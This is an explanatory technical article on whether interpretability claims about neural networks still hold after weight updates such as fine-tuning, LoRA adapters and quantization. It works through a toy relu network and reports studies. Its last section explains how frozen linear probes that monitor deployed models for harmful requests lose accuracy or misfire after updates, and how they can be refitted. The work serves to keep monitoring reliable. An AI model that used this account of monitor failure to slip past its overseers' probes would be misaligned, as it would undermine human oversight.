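# Which interpretability claims survive a weight update: claims about mechanisms and claims about function

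## Kinds of interpretability claim and what it means for one to survive an update

Interpretability research studies the inside of trained neural networks to explain what they do and how. It produces claims such as that one neuron responds to the colour blue, that a handful of components carries out a task, or that the network follows a particular algorithm. Researchers establish each claim for one fixed set of weights. When developers later change the weights, the claim may stay true, become false, or become true of a different part of the network.

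### Weights, activations and updates

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets their values. The network multiplies an input by weights, sums the results, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this layer by layer. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The same weights apply to every input, so only the activations change from one input to the next. A unit, or neuron, is a place in a layer that holds one activation. The nonlinear function in the examples below is relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so relu(2) = 2 and relu(−2) = 0. A unit is active when its activation is above zero.

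A weight update is any change to the parameters of a trained network. The most familiar kind is fine-tuning, which is further training on new data and can change every weight. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a variant that trains far fewer parameters. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, training adjusts only two thin matrices B and A, and the layer uses W + sBA, where s is a scale factor. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains 131,072 parameters instead of about 16.8 million. The developer can keep the adapter separate or merge it by computing the sum once and storing the result.

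Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, in effect rounding it to a coarser grid. On a grid with steps of 0.5, a weight of 1.2 becomes 1. Rounding can erase an adapter's effect, because its change to a weight may be smaller than a grid step. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) calls this loss the "vanishing delta" and reports that an ordinary adapter for a 120-billion-parameter model lost most of its benchmark gains after it was merged into the model's weights. Merging is not always so destructive. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) ran the same adapters both separately and merged on two smaller models, and classifiers that read the models' activations degraded almost identically either way.

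Learning during deployment, where the weights change while the model serves users, is the least common kind of update so far. A chatbot that looks up notes on earlier conversations isn't doing this, because the lookup leaves its weights unchanged. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, describes Titans, a Google Research design with a memory module that adjusts its own weights in small steps when the input is surprising. The largest Titans experiment used a model with 760 million parameters, and no frontier model could learn by changing its weights during use when the essay appeared.

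Most model testing follows a sequence that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The network that researchers examined is the one people use only until its weights are updated. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that after an update the old evaluation describes an earlier snapshot, and that the mechanism behind a behaviour can change while measured performance stays the same. A developer who releases a new version twice a year can repeat the investigation each time. If the model changes daily, a claim that took months to establish is of little use unless it still holds after each update or somebody can recheck it quickly.

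### Five kinds of claim

A network with two inputs and three hidden units is enough to show every kind of claim. Both inputs are at least 0, and the third unit is idle, with all its weights at zero:

- h1 = relu(x1 − x2)
- h2 = relu(x2 − x1)
- h3 = 0
- output = h1 + h2 = |x1 − x2|

On the input (3, 1), unit 1 holds 2 and unit 2 holds 0, so the output is 2. On (1, 3), the two values are swapped and the output is still 2.

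**Weights and neurons.** Some claims concern single numbers or single units, such as *the weight from x1 to unit 1 is 1*. In a language model, such claims are usually also about what the weight or unit does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used an automated pipeline to describe the inputs on which removing a weight changes the model's predictions, then tested each description on new text. In a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) whose weights were mostly zero, 12 to 31% of the weights had a single short description that passed this test.

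**Feature directions.** A layer's activations are a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units, and it encodes a concept if the position of the activations along it indicates whether the concept is present. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers look for directions because a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. In the small network, the direction happens to run along the axis of one unit: *unit 1 is active exactly when x1 exceeds x2*.

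Direction claims vary in strength, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists six levels. The weakest requires only that some decoder can read the feature from the activations better than a predictor without access to them. A higher level requires that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour through the claimed pathway. The most demanding level requires correct predictions about interventions that were not used to build the account. Meeting one level does not always imply meeting another, so after an update a claim may fail at one level and still hold at another.

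**Circuits.** A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers believe performs a task. The small network has one for half of its inputs: *when x1 exceeds x2, the output comes only through unit 1*. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. The selected heads had real causal effects and often contained readable information about the task, but copying their activations into a different prompt did not transfer the computation. To check whether a circuit claim survived an update, researchers therefore need to know whether it was about necessity, readability or transfer.

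**Algorithms.** An algorithm claim names the procedure that the network carries out, such as *the network adds two one-sided differences* (how far x1 exceeds x2 and how far x2 exceeds x1). Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide such an explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its location in the network. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) takes the same division from cognitive science, where David Marr's levels of analysis separate the program that a system executes from the physical parts that execute it. In the small network, the "where" is unit 1 for one difference and unit 2 for the other. Researchers record this pairing in an alignment map.

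*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the view that for a network to run an algorithm, interventions on the network must have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm. The paper offers this as a full causal explanation of one precisely defined behaviour "for one single artifact at a specific time". This leaves open whether the explanation still fits after the weights change.

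**Behaviour.** A behaviour claim concerns inputs and outputs only: *swapping the inputs leaves the output unchanged*.

Claims about weights, neurons, feature directions and circuits are mechanism-level because they name parts of one particular network. Claims about algorithms and behaviour are function-level because they can be true of networks that share no weights. For example, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four that sort the numbers and two that count them. For each procedure, they generated 100 transformers with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks solve the task with at least 96% accuracy, so a claim about accuracy is true of all of them, while a claim about one procedure is true of 100. A claim that also says where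 in a network an algorithm runs belongs to both levels, because the algorithm is function-level and the location is mechanism-level.

### The survival set

The survival set of a claim is the set of all weight settings at which the claim is true. If θ stands for a complete list of a network's weights and C for a claim, then

S(C) = {θ : C is true of the network with weights θ}.

An update takes the network from θ to new weights θ′. The claim survives if θ′ lies in S(C).

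The small network has nine weights, two into each hidden unit and one out of it. The claim that the weight from x1 to unit 1 is 1 fixes that weight and leaves the other eight free. The claim that unit 1 is active exactly when x1 exceeds x2 requires the unit's two incoming weights to be opposite numbers, with the weight from x1 positive. Either claim can therefore become false while the other stays true. Doubling both incoming weights makes the weight claim false but keeps the activity claim true. Changing only the weight from x2, from −1 to −0.5, keeps the weight claim true but makes the activity claim false, because unit 1 then outputs 0.5 on the input (2, 3), where x1 is smaller than x2.

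For behaviour, the closest notion in the literature is the "empirical fiber" used in *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026), the set of all weight settings that give exactly the same outputs as the current one on a given dataset. Lanzillotta and Hofmann found large regions in or near the fiber where a network can move in a straight line while its outputs stay exactly or approximately constant. One source of this freedom is inactive relu units, because small changes to a unit's incoming weights have no effect on inputs that leave it inactive. In a trained network with layers of 64 units, the weights could typically move about 300 times as far along these output-preserving directions as along generic ones before the outputs shifted by more than a small tolerance. The fiber is therefore wide in some directions and very thin in others, so its size alone does not show whether a given round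 of fine-tuning will stay inside it.

A claim's survival set is well defined only if the claim states its range of inputs and its tolerance. The fiber covers only one dataset, so outputs on other inputs may change. Without a tolerance, "the weight is 1" becomes false when the weight moves to 1.0001, even though that change is trivial. Lanzillotta and Hofmann use an output tolerance of 0.001 in their experiments. The small network needs no tolerance because its arithmetic is exact.

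### Four updates to the small network

The updates below change the small network in different ways, and all inputs are still at least 0.

1. Swap units 1 and 2, with all their weights.
2. Double unit 1's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weight.
3. Raise unit 1's outgoing weight from 1 to 1.2.
4. Change the weights so that the network computes 2relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2) − relu(x1). Unit 1 still computes relu(x1 − x2), unit 2 now computes relu(x2), and the formerly idle unit 3 computes relu(x1).

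| Claim | 1: swap | 2: rescale | 3: outgoing weight 1.2 | 4: new combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight: from x1 to unit 1 it is 1 | False; true of unit 2 | False; it is 2 | True | True |
| Direction: unit 1 is active exactly when x1 exceeds x2 | False; true of unit 2 | True | True | True |
| Circuit: in those cases the output comes only through unit 1 | False; true of unit 2 | True | True | False |
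| Algorithm: the network adds two one-sided differences | True, with the locations exchanged | True, with unit 1 on a new scale | False | False if each variable must sit in its own unit |
| Behaviour: swapping the inputs leaves the output unchanged | True | True | False | True |

Swapping the units only reorders a sum, so the output stays the same for every input. The three mechanism-level claims become false as worded, but replacing "unit 1" with "unit 2" makes them true again. Rescaling also preserves the output, because relu(2z) = 2relu(z) and halving the outgoing weight cancels the factor of two. After rescaling, the weight claim is false even if the units are renamed, because no unit has a weight of 1 from x1.

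Both updates are function-preserving reparameterizations. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these in general. If a network computes W2σ(W1x), where σ is the nonlinear function, then replacing W1 with gW1 and W2 with W2g⁻¹ changes no output as long as g only reorders the units or, for relu, multiplies each by a positive number. Attention layers allow far more changes, because g can be any invertible matrix applied to the query weights, with a compensating change to the key weights. Every number in both sets of weights can therefore change while the layer still computes the same function.

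Update 3 changes one weight, and the behaviour claim fails because (3, 1) now gives 2.4 while (1, 3) still gives 2. The weight from x1 to unit 1 is still 1, unit 1 is active on the same inputs as before, and on those inputs the output still comes through unit 1 alone. The algorithm claim also fails, because the network now adds 1.2 times one difference to the other. A looser claim, that the network adds some multiple of each difference, would have survived. Quantization on the grid with steps of 0.5 would return the changed weight to 1 and make all five claims true again.

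Update 4 gives 2 on both test inputs. On (3, 1) the sum is 4 + 1 − 3, and on (1, 3) it is 0 + 3 − 1. For any inputs of at least 0, the last two terms add up to x2 − x1, and the total is still |x1 − x2|. This is not true for negative inputs, where (−1, −3) gives 4 and (−3, −1) gives 0, so a symmetry claim about all numbers would not have survived. The circuit claim fails even within the permitted range, because all three units now contribute to the output on (3, 1).

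Whether the algorithm claim survives update 4 depends on what counts as a location for a variable. No single unit computes relu(x2 − x1) any more, so the claim fails if each variable must have its own unit. Méloux and colleagues note that a standard measure of fit between algorithm and network assumes this kind of separation. If the map from network to algorithm may mix units, the claim survives, because h1 + h2 − h3 gives the missing difference and adding h1 to it gives the output. An algorithm claim must therefore specify which maps it allows before we can say whether it survives this update.

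The number of updates each claim survives in the table is weak evidence about which kind of claim lasts longest, because it depends on which four updates the table includes. The weight claim, for example, survives updates 3 and 4 because they happen to leave that weight unchanged.

### How to find out whether a claim survived

There are several ways to learn whether the new weights lie in the survival set. The easiest is to work it out from what the update changes. If we know that an update is a pure swap or rescaling, we know without testing that every behaviour claim holds. Mechanism-level claims can also be checked this way. Update 3 changes only a weight that leaves unit 1, and the unit's activation depends only on what comes before it, so the weight claim and the activity claim still hold.

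A developer can sometimes certify a whole region of weights before an update. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) computes what it calls locally invariant domains, which are connected regions of weight settings where a behavioural specification provably holds. An update that stays inside the region needs no further test of that specification. By contrast, *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of testing a model's outputs can guarantee that it will still avoid a list of forbidden answers after a single training step.

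Unless we know in advance whether a claim survives an update, we have to test it again. A frozen check applies the old test unchanged to the new weights. For a direction claim, the test is usually a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. In the small network, a probe could output "x1 is larger" whenever unit 1 is active. After the swap, this frozen probe is wrong on every pair of unequal inputs, although unit 2 now carries the same information. A refit check retrains the probe on the new activations. The retrained probe reads unit 2 and passes, which shows that the frozen probe failed because the feature had moved.

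In trained language models, the two checks can differ by degrees. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a frozen probe, fitted to the original model, fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered roughly half of the frozen probe's drop. The rest is harder to interpret, and the paper does not separate information that moved from information that was lost.

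A frozen check includes the threshold as well as the direction. Suppose the probe raises an alarm when unit 1 exceeds 1, which at first means that x1 leads by more than 1. After update 2, it goes off at any lead above 0.5. The probe still ranks all inputs in the same order, so any score based on ranking stays perfect while false alarms increase. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that after harmless updates to language models, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold shifted while AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks positive cases above negative ones, changed little.

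Refitting has its own weakness, because a flexible enough search may find a match that means little. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network on exclusive-or (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1) and tested two candidate algorithms against it. Both fitted the network perfectly, each in several places. A successful refit after an update therefore shows only that the claim passes the test, which is weak evidence if the test is lenient.

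Rediscovery is needed when neither the old test nor a refitted one can settle whether a claim still holds. This happens to the circuit claim after update 4. The route through unit 1 no longer accounts for the output when x1 exceeds x2, and neither unit 2 nor unit 3 can take its place. Tests of the output can't detect the change, because the output is the same as before for all permitted inputs. To explain how the network now gets 2 from the input (3, 1), a researcher has to go back to the weights and work out the new route from scratch.

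## Claims about particular weights and neurons

The narrowest interpretability claims concern a single neuron or a single weight. In *Flash Interpretability*, Davies (2025) examined individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. To see which words each neuron favours, Davies passed its incoming weights through the model's final layer, which normally turns activations into word probabilities. Neuron 1,442 in layer 26 favoured "dog", "puppy" and words for dog in other languages. When Davies forced this neuron's output to a high value, the probability that the model would complete "My favourite animal is" with "dog" rose above 0.9.

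### Address and role

This result supports two different claims. A claim by address names the place: *neuron 1,442 in layer 26 promotes the word "dog"*. A claim by role names only the job: *some neuron in layer 26 promotes the word "dog"*. If Sᵢ is the set of weight settings at which neuron i does the job, the address claim has the survival set Sᵢ, while the role claim has the union

S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ.

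The role claim therefore survives every update that the address claim survives, as well as updates that move the role to another neuron in the layer. But it is less useful, because anyone who wants to switch the neuron off still has to find it.

The two survival sets differ so much because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, write this out for a network that computes W₂η(W₁x), where η is a nonlinear function applied to each neuron separately. If P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, then

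W₂Pᵀη(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPη(W₁x) = W₂η(W₁x).

The first step works because η is the same for every neuron, and the second because PᵀP is the identity. A layer of n neurons can be ordered in n! ways, and the network computes the same function in all of them. For 10 neurons, n! is 3,628,800, and for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B it has more than 53,000 digits. ReLU units can also be rescaled by any positive factor without changing the function, provided their outgoing weights are divided by the same factor.

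It follows that an address claim can't be deduced from a network's function unless it is true of every neuron in the layer. For example, swapping the first two units of the |x1 − x2| network made the claims about unit 1 false but left every output the same. In a relu network, rescaling can change a single weight to any value with the same sign, but it doesn't change the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight of the same unit.

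Role claims survive reordering, but the network's function doesn't determine whether they are true either. The fourth update to the |x1 − x2| network left no unit that computes relu(x2 − x1), although the outputs stayed the same.

### Why addresses usually persist through one update

The symmetry argument shows which networks are possible, but fine-tuning starts from one particular network and changes it in small steps. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) show that, with standard training methods, shuffling the neurons and then training gives the same result as training and then shuffling. Training therefore favours no particular order, and a trained network inherits its order from its starting weights. This fails for unusual methods, such as one that sets each neuron's learning rate by its index.

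Zhu and colleagues used this fact to detect which models descend from which. They took 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter architecture, matched the neurons of each pair by similarity, and tested whether matched neurons had similar indices. For each of the 69 related pairs, the probability of such strong agreement by chance was less than about 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of these models, Llemma, had trained on a further 750 billion tokens (word pieces) after Llama 2, more than a third of the number used in the original training. Partial agreement across many thousands of neurons would also produce a probability this small, so the result does not show that every neuron kept its place.

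A neuron's function can also change while its position in the network stays the same. Davies compared the original Llama 3.1 8B with its Instruct version, which developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, and found that 75.4% of the neurons still had the same top word. The figure is rough, since a small change in weights can reorder two nearly tied words. The "dog" neuron kept its top word, and forcing its output up made the Instruct model talk about dogs whenever Davies asked about its favourite animal.

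*Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) points to a similar rate of loss. It compares the neurons that respond to particular kinds of instruction in LLaMA-7B before and after fine-tuning. Neurons identified both times made up 56 to 62% of all those identified at either time. If the two sets are the same size, about three quarters of the original neurons were still in the set after fine-tuning.

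Switching off neurons at the positions identified before the update (a frozen check) gives stronger evidence. *CRANE* (2026) identified neurons tied to particular languages in the base version of LLaMA2-7B, then disabled the neurons at the same positions in the chat version. Performance in the target language fell there too, most clearly for Vietnamese, so at least some of the neurons had kept their function.

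A few neurons seem especially durable. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found three neurons that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model needs to function, and seven that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs. Disabling the neurons in the same positions in other versions from each family raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from single digits to tens of thousands for Qwen and to millions for Llama. The paper attributes this to the architecture, but models in one family often come from the same training run, which would explain the result equally well.

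Some single weights are just as critical. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting a handful of weights to zero in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity 3,663-fold. In five other models, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect, so even the role claim that some weights are this critical may not hold in every model.

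A LoRA adapter that changes only the attention layers leaves these weights unchanged because they are outside those layers. Claims about their values therefore still hold, but their importance may change because they now receive different activations. Training only the largest weights reduced OLMo-1B's accuracy on four-choice science questions from about 61% to chance level, while training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised it to about 64%.

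### Long training and separate copies

Evidence about longer training comes mostly from small models. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 Small trained from different random starting weights. They called a neuron universal if its activity closely tracked that of some neuron in another copy. Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal 100,000 training steps later. The rate was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the middle layers. These rates somewhat overstate how long claims about particular neurons last, because a neuron that changed from one function shared across copies to another would still count as universal.

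Training can also change what neurons respond to while performance stays steady. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, kept training small networks long after they had learned their task. Their internal responses to a given input slowly rotated, because inputs the networks had learned to ignore kept slightly changing the weights. In the simplest network, the rate of drift grows with the cube of the learning rate.

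These networks were mostly linear, and a linear layer can rotate in arbitrarily small steps without changing the output. ReLU layers have less freedom, because the straight path between two orderings of the units passes through a point where the swapped units both have the same averaged weights. A unit's function could still move gradually to an idle unit. The result is therefore a reason to recheck claims about particular weights and neurons after many updates, but it does not show how quickly such claims become wrong in a language model.

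A neuron's index in one model doesn't help find its counterpart in a separately trained copy. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starts and found no agreement between their neuron indices at any of four checkpoints. Claims about what a neuron does often fail to carry over too. At the last checkpoint, only 5.7% of neurons in Nandan and colleagues' copies were universal, meaning they had a close match in the other copies. The share ranges from 2.4 to 11.3% depending on how close a match has to be. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported 1 to 5%. Disabling universal neurons disrupted predictions far more than disabling others did.

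If an update only shuffles neurons, finding them again is easy. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) shuffled the neurons of three networks, including two standard image classifiers, and recovered every position by matching weights. Matching can help even between separately trained models. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) reordered the weight changes from fine-tuning one model to fit another, and reported gains of 1.4 to 5.7 points on language tasks with a standard matching method. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that, for certain pairs of network sequences, a single reordering aligns each network in one sequence with its counterpart in the other. A record of where each neuron moved might therefore remain usable over several updates.

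Matching neurons cannot make a claim hold if the neurons now do different things. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied an image classifier, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on identical data in the same order. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. Reordering the neurons did not bring the solutions closer together, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions. Halfway through training, only very large changes had this effect. Fine-tuning was generally even more stable, although some language models became less stable after longer pretraining.

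### Explanations of single weights

In most networks, it is hard to say what a single weight is for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested their descriptions of single weights on two ordinary, dense transformers and two weight-sparse ones, in which 98 to 99% of the weights are zero. A language model wrote each description as a short rule. For example, one weight in a model trained on Python code matters at the words "import" and "from".

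To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applies. If L₀ is the loss (prediction error) of the intact model, L₁ the loss without the weight and L₂ the loss after this partial restoration, then

recovery = 1 − (L₂ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀).

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001. This reverses 0.009 of the 0.010 increase, so recovery is 0.9. A second test restores the weight everywhere else, which should recover little. A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75 in the first test and at most 0.25 in the second, and if the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

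The strictest version of the test, which required a rule to hold reliably across ten further text samples, gave lower pass rates than the 12 to 31% reported overall. In the two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in the dense ones. Dense models spread each feature over many weights and use each weight for many features, so removing one weight has a small, scattered effect. In one of the dense models, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights was stable from one text sample to the next, compared with 85 to 90% in the sparse models.

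These tests used new text but the same weights. An explanation describes the weight's effect on the output of the whole network, so it would hold after retraining only if the weight stayed nonzero and the neurons at both ends kept the same functions. The rest of the network must also not learn to produce the same effect, because removing the weight would then no longer change the output.

The weight's exact value matters less, because rescaling a ReLU network changes the value but not the effect of setting it to zero. A frozen check would keep the old rule and repeat the removal and restoration on the new weights. A refit check would have the language model write new rules, and the best results in the original study required about 100 candidate rules per weight.

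Retraining from a new random start would normally change which neuron has which role. Fixing a pattern of weights at zero before training could prevent this, because neurons with different permitted connections are no longer interchangeable. Bürgin and colleagues show that such patterns can lead to the same neuron having the same role after each training run, but do not always do so. For instance, a neuron with no connection to one pixel may still be able to fill the same role as a neuron with that connection, because neighbouring pixels can indicate the missing pixel's brightness.

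### Updates that leave the released file unchanged

Some claims about weights concern an entire file. Developers often release language models in a 4-bit format, which stores each weight as one of 16 integer codes, with a scale for each block of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmark reports, safety reviews and external sign-offs all refer to one exact set of codes and scales. Fine-tuning the model or merging an adapter into it produces a different file, so the developer has to repeat the evaluations.

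Their method stores new knowledge in the gaps that rounding leaves. On a grid with steps of 0.5, every weight between 0.75 and 1.25 rounds to 1. The model can therefore run with any weight in that interval, called a cell, while the stored code stays the same. Liu and colleagues trim 1% of the cell's width from each end, which here leaves 0.755 to 1.245, and compute the weight as

w = ŵ + M tanh(sb).

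Here ŵ is the stored value, M is the distance to the nearer end of the trimmed cell (0.245 in the example), s is a constant, and b is a number that training adjusts through two thin matrices, as in a LoRA adapter. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, training cannot push the weight out of its cell. The developer ships the update as a separate file, and deleting that file restores the released model.

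Liu and colleagues prove that rounding the updated weights with the original scales gives the original codes, as long as the number format is precise enough to preserve the trimmed margin. The scales have to stay fixed because quantizers usually set a block's scale from its largest weight, so recomputing the scale after that weight changes can change the codes of other weights in the block.

In the largest test, all 24 billion weights under the constraint returned their original codes. The only exceptions were in two long runs, where one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell on the sixth consecutive update. Across several released models, the method successfully added 83 to 99% of a set of new facts.

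Each update uses up some of the room in the cells. In 1.7-billion-parameter models, 78 to 85% of the room remained after each task. Rounding the weights again restores the room but creates a new file, and benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 points across five such re-roundings. It is not yet known whether developers can repeat the cycle indefinitely. Over nine re-roundings, the scales grew by a third and had not levelled off.

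If the file is unchanged, the developer can recover the evaluated model exactly, and every weight in use is within a known distance of its stored value. A claim that a weight rounds to a particular code therefore survives any update that keeps every weight inside its rounding cell.

Claims about behaviour may not survive an update even if every weight still rounds to its released code, because users interact with the updated weights themselves. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the original validation applies to those weights. In one sequence of updates, the update for the first task alone lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, by 8.2 points. In another experiment, they took the weights from a training run that had gone badly wrong and moved each one to the nearest value that rounds to its released code. The resulting model had a perplexity of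 about 2.1 million.

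## Claims about directions that probes read

Researchers usually test claims about feature directions with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b.

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of probe weights and b is a constant. The weights define a direction, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it. Developers use such probes to monitor deployed models, for example to flag harmful requests, because a probe takes much less compute to run than a second language model.

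### Three claims about a working probe

When a probe for harmful requests works, three claims are true of the layer it reads:

- *Representation:* the activations contain information about harmfulness, so some function of them predicts it.
- *Linear readability:* at least one direction predicts it.
- *Direction:* this particular direction, w, predicts it.

At a fixed standard of accuracy, the direction claim implies linear readability, which in turn implies representation. The survival sets are therefore nested:

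S(direction) ⊆ S(linear readability) ⊆ S(representation).

A rotation can make the direction claim false while the other two stay true. Suppose a layer has two units. Two harmful prompts give the activations (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two harmless prompts give (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The probe reads the first coordinate, so w = (1, 0) and b = 0. An update then rotates every activation around the origin by an angle θ, so the first coordinate of (x, y) becomes x cos θ − y sin θ.

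| Rotation | Frozen probe's scores, harmful prompts | Frozen probe's scores, harmless prompts | AUC, frozen probe | AUC, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2, 2 | −2, −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 1.23, 2.23 | −2.23, −1.23 | 1 | 1 |
| 75° | −0.45, 1.48 | −1.48, 0.45 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 90° | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

AUC, also called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. At 75°, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

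If an update rotates the model's activations by an angle θ, a refitted probe reads the direction (cos θ, sin θ) and separates the prompts perfectly at every angle. The model's outputs can also stay the same, because the update can change the next layer's weights to undo the rotation.

The frozen probe still works at 30°, so the direction claim holds. That claim requires only that w predict the property, not that w be the best direction for doing so. In this example, the ranking stays perfect until the angle passes about 63°.

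Drift means that a linear probe can still read the property after an update, but not along the old direction. Erasure means that the information is gone. If the update sent harmful and harmless prompts to the same points, no probe, linear or nonlinear, could tell them apart. In an intermediate case, the information remains but is no longer linearly readable. If the harmful prompts moved to (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the harmless ones to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line would separate them, but the product of the two coordinates would.

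### How often frozen probes fail

Duan ran frozen checks on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, with probes for harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and what Duan calls refusal-compliance. The refusal-compliance probe separated unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar, on prompts from XSTest, a test set whose safe questions deliberately contain alarming words.

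Duan trained the probes on activations at the last token of the prompt. Each property had five probes at each of six depths, each trained on a different sample of the data. The twelve updates were five forms of quantization, three LoRA adapters, merged versions of those adapters, and one QLoRA adapter, which is an adapter trained on top of a quantized model. The LoRA adapters taught general instruction following, refusal, and the removal of personal information from text. Three of the quantized formats existed only for Qwen, which left 21 updated models and 2,520 combinations of model, update, property, depth and training sample.

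Before the full run, Duan decided to count a drop in AUC of at least 0.05 as large and a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all forms | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
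| QLoRA adapter | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve what the network computes, which seems to leave the activations almost unchanged. Fine-tuning has no such constraint. The percentages are less precise than the number of combinations suggests, because the five probes at each depth read the same activations and the results for merged adapters repeat those for the separate ones. The fine-tuning results come from eight training runs, four per model. But when Duan retrained the refusal adapter with three random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024.

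The frequency of large drops also depended on the property, with 7.9% of the XSTest probes affected, 21.0% of the high-stakes probes, 35.9% of the harmfulness probes and 57.1% of the personal-information probes. The personal-information figure may be high partly because one of the adapters directly changed how the model handles personal information. Duan also suggests that such a narrow property may lie along directions in which activations vary little, which fine-tuning could displace more easily. But the XSTest probes remained fairly stable under refusal training, so training on a behaviour does not always break the related probe.

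Part of the spread comes from the way AUC measures loss. The order of fragility is exactly the reverse of the order of starting AUC, which was 0.993 for XSTest, 0.983 for high stakes, 0.946 for harmfulness and 0.848 for personal information. Suppose the scores of each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, and let d′ be the distance between the two averages divided by that spread. Then

AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

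where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Losing a fifth of d′ lowers an AUC of 0.993 to 0.975, but it lowers an AUC of 0.848 to 0.794. Only the second loss passes Duan's threshold of 0.05. Personal information is still the more fragile property on this scale, because its median drop corresponds to a loss of roughly 31% of d′, compared with 8% for XSTest.

### Drift and erasure

A frozen probe can fail after an update because the information moved or because it disappeared. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases. The median new probe recovered 98.1% of the lost AUC. For example, if a frozen probe's AUC had fallen from 0.900 to 0.800, a new probe with that recovery would score 0.898.

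Duan then tried to repair the old probes without any labels. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map A that turns each new activation h′ into an estimate of the old one. The frozen probe reads the mapped activation, and its score is

w · (Ah′) + b = (Aᵀw) · h′ + b.

The repair therefore finds a new direction, Aᵀw, in the updated model. Of 216 combinations, 105 did not need repair, and the map repaired the other 111 by a lenient standard, which required recovering at least half of the lost AUC or bringing the AUC above 0.70. The scores are more convincing. Personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 and returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Harmfulness probes returned to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951.

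This is good evidence of drift, because a map applied to the new activations can't add information that they lack. The map also couldn't have learned the properties from labels, because it was fitted without any, and one map per updated layer worked for all four probes. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on pairing activations from the same prompt.

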